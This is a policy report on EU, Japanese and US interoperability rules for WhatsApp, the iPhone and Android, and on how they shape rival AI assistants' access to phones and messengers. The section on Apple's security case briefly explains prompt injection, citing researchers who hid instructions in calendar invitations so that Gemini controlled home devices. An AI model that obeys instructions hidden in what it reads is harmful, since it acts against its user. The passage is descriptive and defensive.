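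BirdyChat is an example of what the law was supposed to make possible. A consultant can use it under a work email address to message a client's phone number on WhatsApp, and the client doesn't have to install anything. Without the connection, the maker of a new work messenger would have to persuade both of them to join.

But WhatsApp users can receive messages from other services only after turning the function on in the settings. A writer for Digitec, a Swiss retailer with its own magazine, thought this made the function largely useless. The writer couldn't test it because Haiket offered only a waiting list and the connection did not work in Switzerland, which is outside the European Economic Area.

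BEREC had examined these arrangements months before the launch. Meta planned to ask WhatsApp users for consent when the function first appeared, again when a new app connected, and again if a person from an outside app wrote to someone who had not yet agreed. BEREC welcomed the principle of asking first, but warned that the process should not make group chats too difficult to use. A request from an outside user would show a phone number but no name or picture, even if the number was in the recipient's contacts, and BEREC thought people might reject requests from friends they couldn't recognise. It also wanted outside apps to work on several devices, as WhatsApp does. It found no performance targets in Meta's terms for judging whether outside messages arrived as reliably as WhatsApp's own.

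BirdyChat opened to everyone in Europe on 5 May 2026. According to BirdyChat figures reported by PPC Land (2026), 50,000 people had joined the app's waiting list, and about 40 million European WhatsApp users would see a notice about BirdyChat in their settings. That is about one person on the waiting list for every 800 users due to see the notice. Neither company appears to have published how many people have turned on the connection or sent a message through it.

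Group chats followed in early December 2026. By then BirdyChat had changed its name to Balsio (Telecompaper, *WhatsApp opens group chats to people on other messaging apps*, 2026). It was still the only outside app that supported them (Stan, *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app*, 2026). The launch came 15 months after the legal deadline for groups, but Meta had said in 2025 that it would offer them once its partners were ready, so the partners may have caused part of the delay.

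### Spam, encryption and innovation

Spam is the most practical objection to connecting messengers, and Google's experience suggests it is serious. WhatsApp's settings include a warning that spam and scams may be more common in chats with outside apps, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Meta can't read encrypted messages, so it identifies spammers partly by how their accounts behave. An account that sends thousands of messages a second, for example, probably belongs to a spammer. If an outside company puts its own server between its users and Meta, Meta loses some of the information about how those accounts behave.

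But the outside company can look for the same behaviour, and Meta can limit or suspend a connection that causes trouble. WhatsApp users also see a request before a conversation with a stranger begins. These protections should work well enough with one or two small partners, but they could be less effective if dozens of companies connected and some did little to check their users.

The objection about encryption is strongest where the outside company handles information badly. Requiring the same level of encryption protects a message while it travels, but not after the outside app has decrypted it on someone's phone, where an untrustworthy app could copy it. WhatsApp users already take a similar risk with every message they send, since the recipient can take a screenshot, but they may not know how another company's app treats their conversations. A clear label and the option to decline help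 address this, which is a fair argument for asking WhatsApp users before they receive outside messages.

Connecting services could also slow innovation, because a company that wants to change its protocol has to keep its partners' apps working. For example, BEREC says a newer encryption standard, Messaging Layer Security, could make it easier for outside users to have several devices, but moving WhatsApp to it might make the whole system more complicated. However, Article 7 covers only basic functions, and Meta can give its own users new features without waiting for anyone. The American condition held back innovation more obviously, since it stopped AOL from launching a whole category of service.

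So far, users of outside apps have suffered more than WhatsApp's own users. In early 2025 BEREC found that Meta's specifications did not let people edit or delete messages sent to or from an outside app. The WhatsApp specifications, unlike Messenger's, also did not mention emoji reactions or typing indicators. An outside app is less of a threat to WhatsApp if its users get fewer features when they message WhatsApp users.

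### Why rivals may not want to connect

Article 7 lets rivals connect but doesn't require them to, and the first two that did were small. A messenger that promises its users privacy has a reason to hesitate, because their messages to people on WhatsApp would pass through Meta's servers. Meta could not read the messages but could see who was writing to whom. BEREC notes that Meta also collects the IP addresses of people on connected apps to estimate where they are.

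Connecting also carries a commercial risk in Bourreau's model, because it gives people less reason to install the smaller messenger. BirdyChat avoids much of this problem because it sells a separate place for work and doesn't need to replace WhatsApp. The risk is greater for a general messenger meant to replace WhatsApp entirely.

The duty has little effect on Meta for now because the partners are so small. Demand for connected messengers is hard to judge from this, since the connection reaches one unfamiliar app and is switched off in people's settings. A fairer test would be whether people used it if WhatsApp displayed outside contacts by name and asked for consent only once.

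### American proposals

The United States has no federal law like Article 7. In 2019 Senators Mark Warner, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the ACCESS Act, which would have required large communications platforms to let users move their data and exchange messages with competing services. The House Judiciary Committee approved another version in June 2021, but the full House never voted on it. Senators have since reintroduced the bill, but Congress has not passed it.

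Utah went further in March 2025, when its governor signed the Digital Choice Act. The law requires social media companies to let people take their data, including their connections to other users, to a competing service. It also requires the companies to use open protocols, so that people on different services can choose to share posts and other information. The law set a start date of 1 July 2026 for both requirements.

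The Utah law is closer to the ACCESS Act than to Article 7, because it focuses on social networks and covers moving data as well as connecting services. It protects people in only one state, but a company that builds the connections for Utah could offer them elsewhere at little extra cost. It could also limit them to Utah, as Meta has limited WhatsApp's connections to Europe.

### Whether an AI assistant can use these rights

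None of the duties in force gives an AI assistant a right of access to a messaging app. Only providers of what EU law calls "number-independent interpersonal communications services" can use Article 7. These services let people exchange messages with other people they have chosen, whereas people using ChatGPT mainly exchange messages with a computer program. Meta's developer page, *Messaging Interoperability*, likewise requires applicants to be apps that provide messaging services to end users in Europe.

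An AI company could try to qualify by adding conversations between people. ChatGPT has offered group chats since late 2025. But EU law excludes services in which such conversations are only a minor extra, so OpenAI would probably need a messenger that people used for its own sake. Even then, Article 7 would connect only that messenger's users with WhatsApp's. ChatGPT could help OpenAI's users draft replies to friends on WhatsApp, but those friends would gain no right to open a chat with ChatGPT.

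The AOL condition would not have helped AI assistants either. It covered connections only with other messaging companies, although the FCC had noted that "intelligent agent" functions, such as sorting messages and sending news alerts, might one day run on instant messaging.

A messaging service may still welcome AI products for commercial reasons. In *AI Bots Can't Use WhatsApp Anymore*, Rémond contrasts WhatsApp with Discord, a group chat service where the image generator Midjourney has more than 20 million members. Rémond argues that Discord had no competing AI product to protect and gained users by hosting someone else's. Rémond, whose company develops XMPP software, fears that closed messaging apps will now extend their control to AI agents. Google Talk is a reason to take this fear seriously even for services that are open today, because their owners could later close them.

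The Senate's version of the ACCESS Act would have come closest to giving AI products a right of access. It would have let people appoint an outside company to manage their accounts, content and settings on a large platform, if the company registered with the Federal Trade Commission and acted in their interests. An AI agent that reads and answers someone's messages might fit that description, although the senators wrote the bill three years before ChatGPT was released.

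## Apple's control of the iPhone

Apple has more ways to control an AI assistant on the iPhone than Meta has on WhatsApp. It decides whether to allow the assistant's app in the App Store, takes a share of subscriptions, chooses which apps to recommend and controls which of the phone's functions each app can use. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all in the store, and ChatGPT is also available through Siri, Apple's own assistant. But Apple mostly reserves for Siri the functions that would let an assistant operate the phone. EU law requires Apple to share them, and Apple has responded by keeping its new version of Siri off European iPhones.

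### App review and rankings

Apple reviews every app before it enters the App Store, and every update after that. Its rules for AI assistants are much like those for other apps, with a few additions. An app that sends personal data to another company's AI has to disclose this and ask permission first, and its age rating has to reflect what a chatbot might produce. These requirements are reasonable, but Apple judges whether rivals have met them while also making its own assistant, Siri. In 2023 Apple delayed an update that added AI writing tools to BlueMail, an email app, because the tools might produce text unsuitable for children. BlueMail's maker complained that similar apps had no such restriction, and Apple later approved the update.

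The App Store's charts mainly reflect downloads. Apple's editors choose the lists of recommended apps, and Apple sells advertisements in the search results. Apple could most easily favour a partner in the editors' lists, because they follow no public formula.

Large companies have other ways to promote an assistant on the iPhone. *Unveiling Gatekeeping Practices in Mobile Environments* (Ortiz Freuler, 2023) tested how 27 iPhone apps handled web links and found that Google's and Microsoft's email apps advertised the companies' own browsers when users opened a link. Google could promote Gemini in the same way. A start-up without a popular app depends much more on the App Store.

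### Subscription fees and payment links

When a customer subscribes inside an app, Apple normally takes 30% of the subscription price in the first year and 15% after that. Developers who earn less than $1 million a year from the store can pay 15% from the start. The basic paid plans for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini cost around $20 a month in the United States, so Apple would receive about $72 in the first year and $36 in each later year. It gets nothing from customers who subscribe on the developer's website and then log in to the app.

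For years Apple stopped apps from telling customers that they could pay elsewhere. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued over this and other rules in 2020. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected most of Epic's claims in 2021 but ordered Apple to allow links to outside payment pages. When the order took effect in January 2024, Apple allowed the links but charged a commission of up to 27% on purchases made through them. With a typical card-processing fee of about 3%, a developer could pay about $72 in fees on a $240 subscription, the same as Apple's usual 30% commission on in-app purchases.

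In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and banned any fee on these purchases. That December, an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but ruled that Apple could charge something for the links, and left the lower court to decide how much.

The contempt ruling let AI companies keep nearly all the money when an assistant's app in the American store sent people to a web page to subscribe. How much they keep in the long run depends on the fee the court allows. The European Commission also fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 for restricting payment links, and Apple replaced its European restrictions with a new set of fees. These decisions make subscriptions cheaper to sell, but they don't give assistants any more access to the phone.

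### What Siri and other assistants can do

Apple released iOS 27, the current major version of the iPhone's operating system, on 14 September 2026. AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026) reported that it included a long-awaited overhaul of Siri, which Apple calls Siri AI. According to MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*, Siri can now use personal data in Mail, Messages and Photos, which other chatbots can't. Lovejoy's *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* (2026) reported that a test version in July could also use information from other companies' apps.

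*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), by the economist Fiona Scott Morton of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, lists four kinds of access that an assistant needs from a phone. These are a way for the user to activate it, information about what the user is doing, the ability to act in apps, and resources such as processing power and permission to run in the background. The table compares Siri AI with outside assistants on these points.

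| Function | Siri AI | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Side button | Opens when the user holds it down | Available only in Japan; elsewhere users can assign the separate Action button on newer iPhones |
| Wake word | Answers to "Siri", even when the phone is locked | Can't wake the phone with their own name, though users can ask Siri to open the app |
| Messages | Can search them and send new ones | Can't read Apple's Messages, but can prepare a text for the user to send |
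| Screen content | Can use what is on the screen | Can see a screenshot or a live view if the user shares it |
| Other apps | Can carry out actions that app makers have opened to Siri | Can open an app or connect to its online service, but can't operate the app |
| Background running | Part of the operating system | iOS soon pauses most apps after the user leaves them, with exceptions such as audio |

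These limits hardly matter to someone who wants help with an essay, but they matter more to someone who says "tell Anna I'm running late" while driving. An assistant can sometimes avoid the phone's restrictions by working online. If a user connects a Gmail account to ChatGPT, OpenAI's servers can read the email without going through iOS. The servers can also keep working on a long task after the phone has paused the app. Apple's Messages has no such online connection, so Apple's control is strongest over information and functions that exist mainly on the phone.

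Apple's *What’s new in iOS 27* tells developers that their apps can now use Claude or Gemini through the same software tools as Apple's own models. The maker of a recipe app, for example, can choose which model answers users' cooking questions, but this doesn't let the phone's owner replace Siri.

### OpenAI and Google inside Siri

Apple added ChatGPT to Siri in December 2024. When Siri can't answer a question, it offers to send the question to ChatGPT, and users can also ask for ChatGPT by name. They don't need an account, and Apple said that OpenAI would not store requests from people who hadn't signed in. Reportedly, neither company paid the other, but OpenAI gained a place on a very large number of phones and a chance to sell subscriptions. The new Siri app in iOS 27 starts with Siri and lets users switch to ChatGPT, according to *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and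 ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026).

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's own AI models on Gemini. Apple runs these models under Siri's name, on its devices and in its private cloud system, so the agreement doesn't give the Gemini app any of Siri's privileges. Scott Morton argues that the partnership could lessen competition in AI services, and that the EU's need to investigate it will depend on how well Apple complies with the DMA. If Apple kept other assistants at a disadvantage, Google's technology would power the favoured assistant on both major phone systems.

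Apple may let more assistants into Siri. In March, Bloomberg reported that iOS 27 would let people choose among several through a feature called Extensions. Bloomberg also suggested that this could earn Apple more commission from AI subscriptions, according to MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026). Apple didn't announce the feature at its June conference (Pritchard, *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*, 2026). In September, a programmer found hidden code that would let Claude appear in Siri as ChatGPT does, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026). The code shows that Apple has prepared for other partners, but not when it will admit them or on what terms.

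The commission gives Apple a reason, which Meta lacks, to welcome rival assistants. But Apple stays in charge even when it lets them into Siri, because Siri receives the request first and Apple decides what information to send with it to the other assistant.

### xAI's suit against Apple and OpenAI

In August 2025, Elon Musk's companies X Corp and xAI, the maker of Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI for billions of dollars in a federal court in Texas. The plaintiffs claimed that the ChatGPT arrangement was exclusive in effect, because no other chatbot was built into the iPhone's operating system. They said it gave OpenAI a stream of user questions that rivals needed to improve, and helped both defendants protect monopolies. They also accused Apple of favouring ChatGPT in the App Store, leaving Grok out of prominent lists of recommended apps and delaying updates.

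Apple and OpenAI replied that the arrangement was never exclusive (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims*). OpenAI also called the suit part of a pattern of harassment by Musk, who co-founded the company and later left. When Apple announced ChatGPT's role in 2024, it said it wanted to add other models. But two years later ChatGPT was still the only outside chatbot built into Siri, so the arrangement could have had some of the effects of an exclusive one, whatever the contract's terms were.

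The claim about rankings looks weaker. The Chinese assistant DeepSeek reached the top of the American App Store's free chart in January 2025, and Perplexity led the Indian chart that July, both after Apple had made its agreement with OpenAI. Apple evidently didn't keep other assistants off the charts, though the lists its editors choose could still be biased.

Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the suit in autumn 2025, without deciding whether the claims were true. In September 2026 Musk's companies settled with Apple on confidential terms and asked to drop their claims against it. OpenAI asked to see the settlement, arguing that its terms might undermine the remaining case. The judge ordered the companies to show it to him privately, as Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms* reports. He then refused OpenAI's request because the settlement wasn't relevant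 to the remaining claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

The case against OpenAI continues. No court has ruled on whether the arrangement was exclusive or the rankings unfair, and only the parties to the settlement know whether Apple made any promises about Grok.

### The duty to share the iPhone's functions

Article 6(7) of the DMA comes closest to giving AI assistants a right to Siri's functions. It requires Apple to give outside services free and effective access to the hardware and software features that its own services use through iOS. If Siri can read what is on the screen, a competing assistant should be able to do so just as well. Apple may take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the system's integrity, but it must justify them.

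The duty applies because the European Commission has designated iOS. The DMA also has a category for virtual assistants, but the Commission has never designated one, as Constantin points out. In March 2026, European broadcasters asked it to consider designating assistants including Siri. If it designated Siri, Apple would also have to show users a list of assistants to choose from.

The browser figures described earlier suggest that such a list could help small companies, but the evidence is mixed. Ortiz Freuler cites research on the list of browsers that Microsoft had to show European Windows users from 2010. Internet Explorer's share fell afterward, but it was also falling in countries where Microsoft showed no list.

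In March 2025 the Commission issued two decisions that specified how Apple should comply with Article 6(7). One covered nine iOS features used by connected devices, such as showing notifications on a watch, pairing headphones and transferring files. The other set out how Apple should handle developers' requests for access, including what information to provide and how quickly to respond. Neither dealt with assistants directly, but an AI company can use the request process to ask for access to functions such as the side button.

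The European Commission says that a specification decision doesn't rule on whether a company has broken the law, so it carries no fine. The Commission would have to open a separate case to fine Apple, and the fine could reach 10% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. It has since written detailed measures for AI assistants on Google's Android, but not on the iPhone.

Apple appealed to the EU's General Court against the 2025 decisions, arguing that they forced it to give its technology to competitors and put users' data at risk. In July 2026 the court rejected an older challenge by Apple and upheld its designation as a gatekeeper for iOS and the App Store, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Budington (2026) welcomed the ruling in *European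 Court* as a defence of interoperability. The ruling left Apple's duty to share functions in place but did not decide the appeal over how Apple must do so.

### Features Apple has withheld in Europe

Apple had already delayed several features in the EU, citing the DMA. Its first set of AI features reached European iPhones about five months after American ones. Live translation through AirPods arrived about three months late. Apple also left the EU out of the 2024 launch of iPhone Mirroring, which lets people operate their phone from a Mac.

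Siri AI is a much larger omission. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) announced in June that the new assistant would not come to European iPhones or iPads with iOS 27, or to Apple Watches, which depend on the phone. Europeans can use it on a Mac or a Vision Pro headset, but their iPhones lack the app for returning to old conversations, the Siri mode in the camera and the new writing tools. Developers in the EU also can't test their iPhone apps with Siri AI. One of them, Noel133708, asked in *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers* for an approved way to do so, and an Apple engineer replied with a link to the form for interoperability requests.

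Apple offered to build what it calls a Trusted System Agent, an intermediary through which other assistants could safely use the same functions as Siri AI. It proposed to launch Siri AI in Europe while it introduced this system over 18 months. The European Commission refused. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, said Apple had asked for an exemption from its duties for at least 18 months, during which no other AI agent would have an equal chance on the iPhone. The Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* says that Article 6(7) doesn't stop any company from launching a product, and that the decision is the company's.

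Both sides describe much the same offer, in which Apple wanted to launch its own assistant first and open the functions to others gradually. This would have brought Siri AI to Europeans sooner, but also given Siri a head start of up to a year and a half in a market where early users may matter a great deal.

Apple has also protected its position by withholding the product. Article 6(7) requires Apple to share only what its own services have, so Apple can comply by giving a function to nobody. AOL similarly went without video chat on its own network rather than connect to rival messengers. European users have so far gained nothing from the dispute, since they have neither Siri AI nor a rival with the same abilities. Markeviciute (2026), writing for EU Tech Loop with Euronews, argues that the delay has turned the DMA into a consumer issue, and asks what measurable benefits the law has brought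 to consumers and company founders. But if the Commission had granted Apple an exemption, Apple would have had a strong reason to ask for another the next time it launched a major feature.

Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive when the announcement was made, and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, discussed the dispute on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, reported no breakthrough. Aymeric (2026), in *Siri AI : votre iPhone en sera privé jusqu'au printemps 2027*, reported that by October Siri AI was not due on European iPhones until spring 2027 at the earliest. Citing Bloomberg, Aymeric also wrote that Apple had knowingly used the assistant's absence to pressure Brussels.

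### Apple's privacy and security case

Apple argues that Siri's functions are too dangerous to give to every assistant. It says the Commission's interpretation of the DMA would let any AI system read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app, without the user continuing to see and control what it does. Apple points out that security researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos and to alter files and account settings. It says these risks are growing as the systems become more capable.

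Apple also says that Siri AI protects data in ways Apple can't guarantee for other companies' assistants. Siri handles some requests on the phone and sends others to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed so that even its own staff can't read the data. Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, told the French site Numerama that Siri AI builds an index of a user's communications and other data to find things when asked. He warned that an outside company with the same access could read every message, delete photos and take actions in apps without the user knowing.

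Apple's objections go beyond Siri. In a submission to the EU's review of the DMA, Apple (2025) called for the law's repeal. If the law stayed, Apple wanted it enforced by an agency independent of the Commission. That agency would have to involve data protection and cybersecurity authorities in decisions that affected their fields.

Outside experts largely accept that the danger is real. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and an assistant that reads it follows them as if they came from its user. In 2025 researchers hid instructions in calendar invitations and got Gemini to control the lights and boiler in a home. That December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never be able to prevent such attacks completely.

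But Siri AI reads messages and web pages too, so it needs the same safeguards as its rivals, such as asking the user before buying anything or deleting files.

Pixel Envy also objects that Apple has launched Siri AI in Europe on the Mac, where people can install outside software much more freely. The risk of sharing a device with other assistants evidently didn't stop Apple there. Apple could reasonably answer that people carry more sensitive information on their phones and expect phones to be more tightly controlled. That would justify stronger protections on the iPhone, but it's a weaker reason to let Siri go before other assistants.

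The privacy argument is harder to dismiss, because an outside assistant might send a user's messages to servers that Apple can't inspect. Those messages include what friends wrote, and the friends never agreed to this and the user can't consent for them. The Commission accepts that access needs safeguards, but blames Apple for failing to develop any that meet EU standards. Scott Morton accepts that processing on the phone may be especially difficult to regulate, because it depends on the power of each maker's hardware. But Scott Morton also says that platform owners have used repeated warnings and permission requests to wear down people who choose a competitor, and supports the Commission's approach on Android, where rivals would face the same consent steps as Google's own services.

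The Trusted System Agent could be a sensible answer to much of this if it checked all assistants the same way. Apple could launch Siri AI through it on the same day rivals got access. The main disagreement is therefore about who has to wait while Apple builds it. According to Numerama, Apple said in June that none of its engineers were working on opening Siri AI to competitors.

### The American case over super apps and messaging

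The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Apple in March 2024, accusing it of illegally maintaining a monopoly in smartphones. Part of the case concerns super apps such as WeChat, which contain many small programs for different tasks. Someone who does everything inside one super app can keep using it on an Android phone, so the app makes leaving the iPhone easier. The government says Apple saw this threat, and the complaint quotes an Apple manager who feared that super apps would "let the barbarians in at the gate." According to the government, Apple made such apps harder to build, for instance by restricting how they could display their small programs and take payments.

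The same reasoning applies to AI assistants. If people book taxis and order food through ChatGPT, they may care less about which phone they own, especially now that ChatGPT can run other companies' apps inside a conversation. Apple would then have a reason to limit ChatGPT even if Siri earned no money.

The complaint also says that Apple makes other companies' messaging apps worse by reserving ordinary text messaging for its own app and restricting what those apps can do in the background. Assistants face similar limits. If the government won, a court could order Apple to open some of these functions across the United States, which has no law like Article 6(7).

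Apple denies that it is a monopolist and says the government is trying to design Apple's products. It argues that the integration the government complains about is why people buy iPhones. Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss the case in June 2025, but that ruling changed nothing for assistants, and a trial and appeals could take years.

### The side button in Japan

Japan's smartphone law, the Mobile Software Competition Act, has done more for assistants on the iPhone than the American cases have. It took full effect on 18 December 2025 and requires Apple and Google to allow other app stores and payment systems, and to give outside developers access to phone functions that is comparable to their own. Apple and Google can restrict access for reasons such as security, privacy and the protection of children.

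To comply, Apple let iPhone users in Japan open another company's voice assistant by holding down the side button. It also cut its standard commission in Japan to 21%, plus 5% if the developer uses Apple's payment system. On a $20 monthly subscription paid through Apple's system, Apple's share would fall from $6 to $5.20. The standard rate is 15% for purchases on a website reached through a link in the app.

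The button opens the assistant but doesn't let it read messages or operate other apps, so Japan's change carries much less risk than what the Commission wants in Europe. It also helps rivals less, but it still removes a small, constant advantage for Apple, since many people will use whichever assistant opens first.

Apple has not extended the option worldwide. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Apple was planning to let people in the EU replace Siri as their voice assistant, according to heise online's *Instead of Siri*. Apple has now built the necessary software for Japan, so engineering can't be the main reason people elsewhere still get Siri when they hold down the button.

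## Google's Android and the distribution of Gemini

Google gives Android away. Samsung, Motorola and many other companies build phones on it, and anyone may copy and change the basic code. Yet Google's assistant, Gemini, comes with many of these phones and can do things on them that ChatGPT and Claude can't. An American judge has restricted the contracts through which Google puts Gemini on phones, and the European Commission has ordered Google to share the functions it reserved for Gemini. Google is fighting both decisions in court.

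### How Google controls phones it doesn't make

The free version of Android lacks the Play Store, Maps, YouTube and Google's other apps. A phone maker needs a licence from Google to include them, and few people in Europe or America will buy a phone without them. Huawei's sales outside China collapsed after American sanctions cut it off from Google's apps in 2019. For years Google licensed the Play Store only to companies that also installed its search engine and Chrome browser.

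Google also pays phone makers, mobile networks and browser companies a share of its advertising revenue to make its search engine the default, which most people keep even though they can change it. These payments came to more than $26 billion in 2021, much of it to Apple.

Google has since made agreements with Samsung, Motorola and Lenovo to distribute or promote Gemini. It is also turning Google Assistant, which was already on Android phones, into Gemini, so it doesn't have to persuade their owners to install anything. Rivals can make deals with phone makers too, but often get worse terms. Motorola agreed to put Perplexity's app on its new phones, but not on the home screen, and users can't wake it by voice.

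Android lets people choose another app as their default assistant, but Google kept some of Gemini's functions, such as the "Hey Google" voice command and the ability to operate other apps, almost entirely for its own services.

### The American ruling on search

The US Justice Department sued Google over search in 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly through exclusive contracts, which covered about half of all American searches. No witness at the trial described AI products as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearings did. Much of the argument at those hearings was about whether Google would repeat its conduct with Gemini.

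Mehta (2025) ruled in *United States v. Google LLC* that Google can no longer require phone makers to take Gemini in order to get the Play Store, or pay them for one app on condition that they also feature another. Google also can't stop phone makers from offering rival assistants. A phone maker could therefore install Google's search engine alongside ChatGPT, or Gemini alongside a competing search engine.

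Google accepted most of this in principle but tried to keep more freedom for Gemini when the two sides drafted the final terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Google's draft would have let it withhold Maps from phone makers that didn't also distribute Gemini. Google argued that it had no monopoly in maps, video or AI assistants. The judge refused because Google had used the same method to protect its search engine.

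The judge also rejected Google's plan for multi-year contracts that partners could leave each year. Google could have discouraged them from leaving by raising its payments annually. Default contracts must now end after a year. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) says this will give AI companies a regular chance to compete for default positions. The judgment lasts six years.

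### Search data for AI companies

Google must also share some of its search data with competitors that meet security standards and have a plan to compete with it. AI companies can qualify, and the judge said OpenAI should have no trouble renewing its qualified status each year.

An assistant needs a search engine, or something like one, to answer questions about recent events. Witnesses told the court that a new company can fairly quickly build an index of web pages good enough for 80% of questions. The other 20% need obscure pages that are hard to find. Google receives nine times as many searches as all its rivals combined, so it has had far more chances to learn where those pages are.

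Each qualified company gets one copy of part of Google's index. The copy lists web addresses, when Google last visited them and how likely they are to be spam, but the company has to collect the pages itself. Google must also share some data on what people searched for and clicked on, and supply search results for up to five years. In the first year a company can use Google's results for at most 40% of its searches, and the limit then falls so that the company has to build its own search technology. The judge did not require Google to share the data it uses to train Gemini.

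This helps a company like OpenAI make ChatGPT better at finding information. It does not let ChatGPT read the screen or send a message on an Android phone. The judge also refused to ban Google from favouring its own products.

### Why Google can still pay for defaults

The Justice Department had also asked Judge Mehta to make Google sell Chrome, and perhaps Android later, to stop nearly all its search-related payments to distributors, and to show users a list of search engines to choose from. Mehta refused all of these requests. He thought that Google had not used its ownership of Chrome or Android to break the law, and that lists of search engines had not been shown to increase competition.

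Whether to ban the payments was a harder decision, because the judge accepted that they discourage phone makers from trying Google's competitors. But if Google had to stop paying, Apple and Samsung would probably keep its search engine anyway, since their customers prefer it, and Google would save tens of billions of dollars. If they chose a worse search engine that did pay, many users would switch back to Google, and the phone makers would earn less. Either way, Apple and Samsung would have less money for new products, and phone prices might rise.

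The growth of AI was the deciding factor. During the first trial, investors considered search a hopeless business to enter, but by 2025 they were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI companies that could take users from Google. Mehta hoped this money would keep Google from outbidding everyone for the best positions, and said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

The California Lawyers Association notes that many people found this the most jarring part of the ruling, because the same judge had found that the payments harmed competition. The judge's hope is also more realistic for OpenAI, which can afford to bid against Google for a place on Samsung's phones, than for a start-up that has a good assistant but can't afford to bid, even if the contract comes up for renewal every year.

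### The appeals

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked for the ruling to be paused in the meantime. The Justice Department and the states filed their own appeals in February. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports that Google told the appeals court it had won "fair and square" because Apple and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, chose the search engine that served their users best. Google also objects to sharing its data and to letting AI companies benefit.

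The government wants the court to reconsider Google's payments to be the default. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) argues that a judge must ensure a remedy restores competition before considering its effect on companies such as Apple. The states warn that without a ban on the payments, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

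The restrictions on Gemini contracts seem less likely to be overturned than the data-sharing duty. Google itself proposed a version of them, and the government says Google doesn't dispute that its contracts with Android phone makers and networks were exclusive. But the court could still overturn the restrictions if Google persuades it that the company never had an illegal monopoly.

Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case quickly, with arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The appeals court had not set a date by 21 October. Google and the government are still arguing before the trial court over how to carry out the remedies.

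### The European decision on Android

The European Commission took up rival assistants' access to Android, which the American case did not address. On 27 January 2026, it began to specify how Google must provide that access under the same DMA duty that applies to Apple. It published draft measures in April and issued its decision on 16 July. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone.

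The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 functions that Google must share. For five of them, Google may require an assistant to pass certification first.

| Function | What a rival assistant could do | Certification allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Home button or navigation bar | Open when the user holds it down | No |
| Wake word | Answer to its own name, even when the screen is off | No |
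| App data on the phone | Search information from several apps in one place | Yes |
| Context-aware suggestions | Show a flight number, unasked, when a friend asks about the flight | Yes |
| Live sound, camera and screen | Recognise an object or guide the user through a task | No |
| Actions that apps offer | Send a message or schedule a meeting | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate a shopping app in the background, as a person would | Yes |
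| Phone settings | Change the brightness or turn off Bluetooth | Yes |
| Google's models on the phone | Use them on the same terms as Google's own services | No |
| Other models on the phone | Install and run its own models | No |
| Background running | Continue a task while the user does something else | No |

Google must provide all this free, including on phones made by other companies, and can't make it harder to use than its own version. A rival doesn't have to be the phone's default assistant to qualify. When Gemini gets a new capability within one of these functions, rivals must get it at the same time. Users decide which assistants may use each function, and apps can decide which data and actions to make available.

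Google must make most of the changes in Android 18, and no later than 1 August 2027. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, so that a user could ask one for directions and another to play music. Google must accept applications for certification from 1 May 2027 and decide on each within four weeks. Like the Apple decisions, this one carries no fine.

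According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), a second decision on the same day requires Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines from January 2027, and chatbots that can search the web are eligible to receive it.

The Commission did not restrict the sale of defaults. Phone makers can still choose which apps to install and charge for the best positions. A Samsung phone sold in Germany in 2028 could therefore let Claude do everything Gemini does and still come with Gemini ready to use, because Google paid Samsung for the placement. In the United States, the judge has limited what Google can demand in such a deal, but Google can still keep rival assistants from using the phone functions that Gemini uses. A rival assistant would benefit from having both remedies in the same country.

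### Google's security objections

Google says the European decision gives outside apps dangerous control over the phone. In *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*, Siddiqui (2026) reports Google's warning that deep system access would bypass safety protections built into the hardware. Google also says the search decision could expose people's personal searches to its rivals.

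The concern about phones is reasonable, since users may agree to a permission request without reading it. But Gemini carries the same risk, as the calendar attack described earlier showed. Google's argument applies most strongly to careless or dishonest companies, and certification is a sensible way to keep them out.

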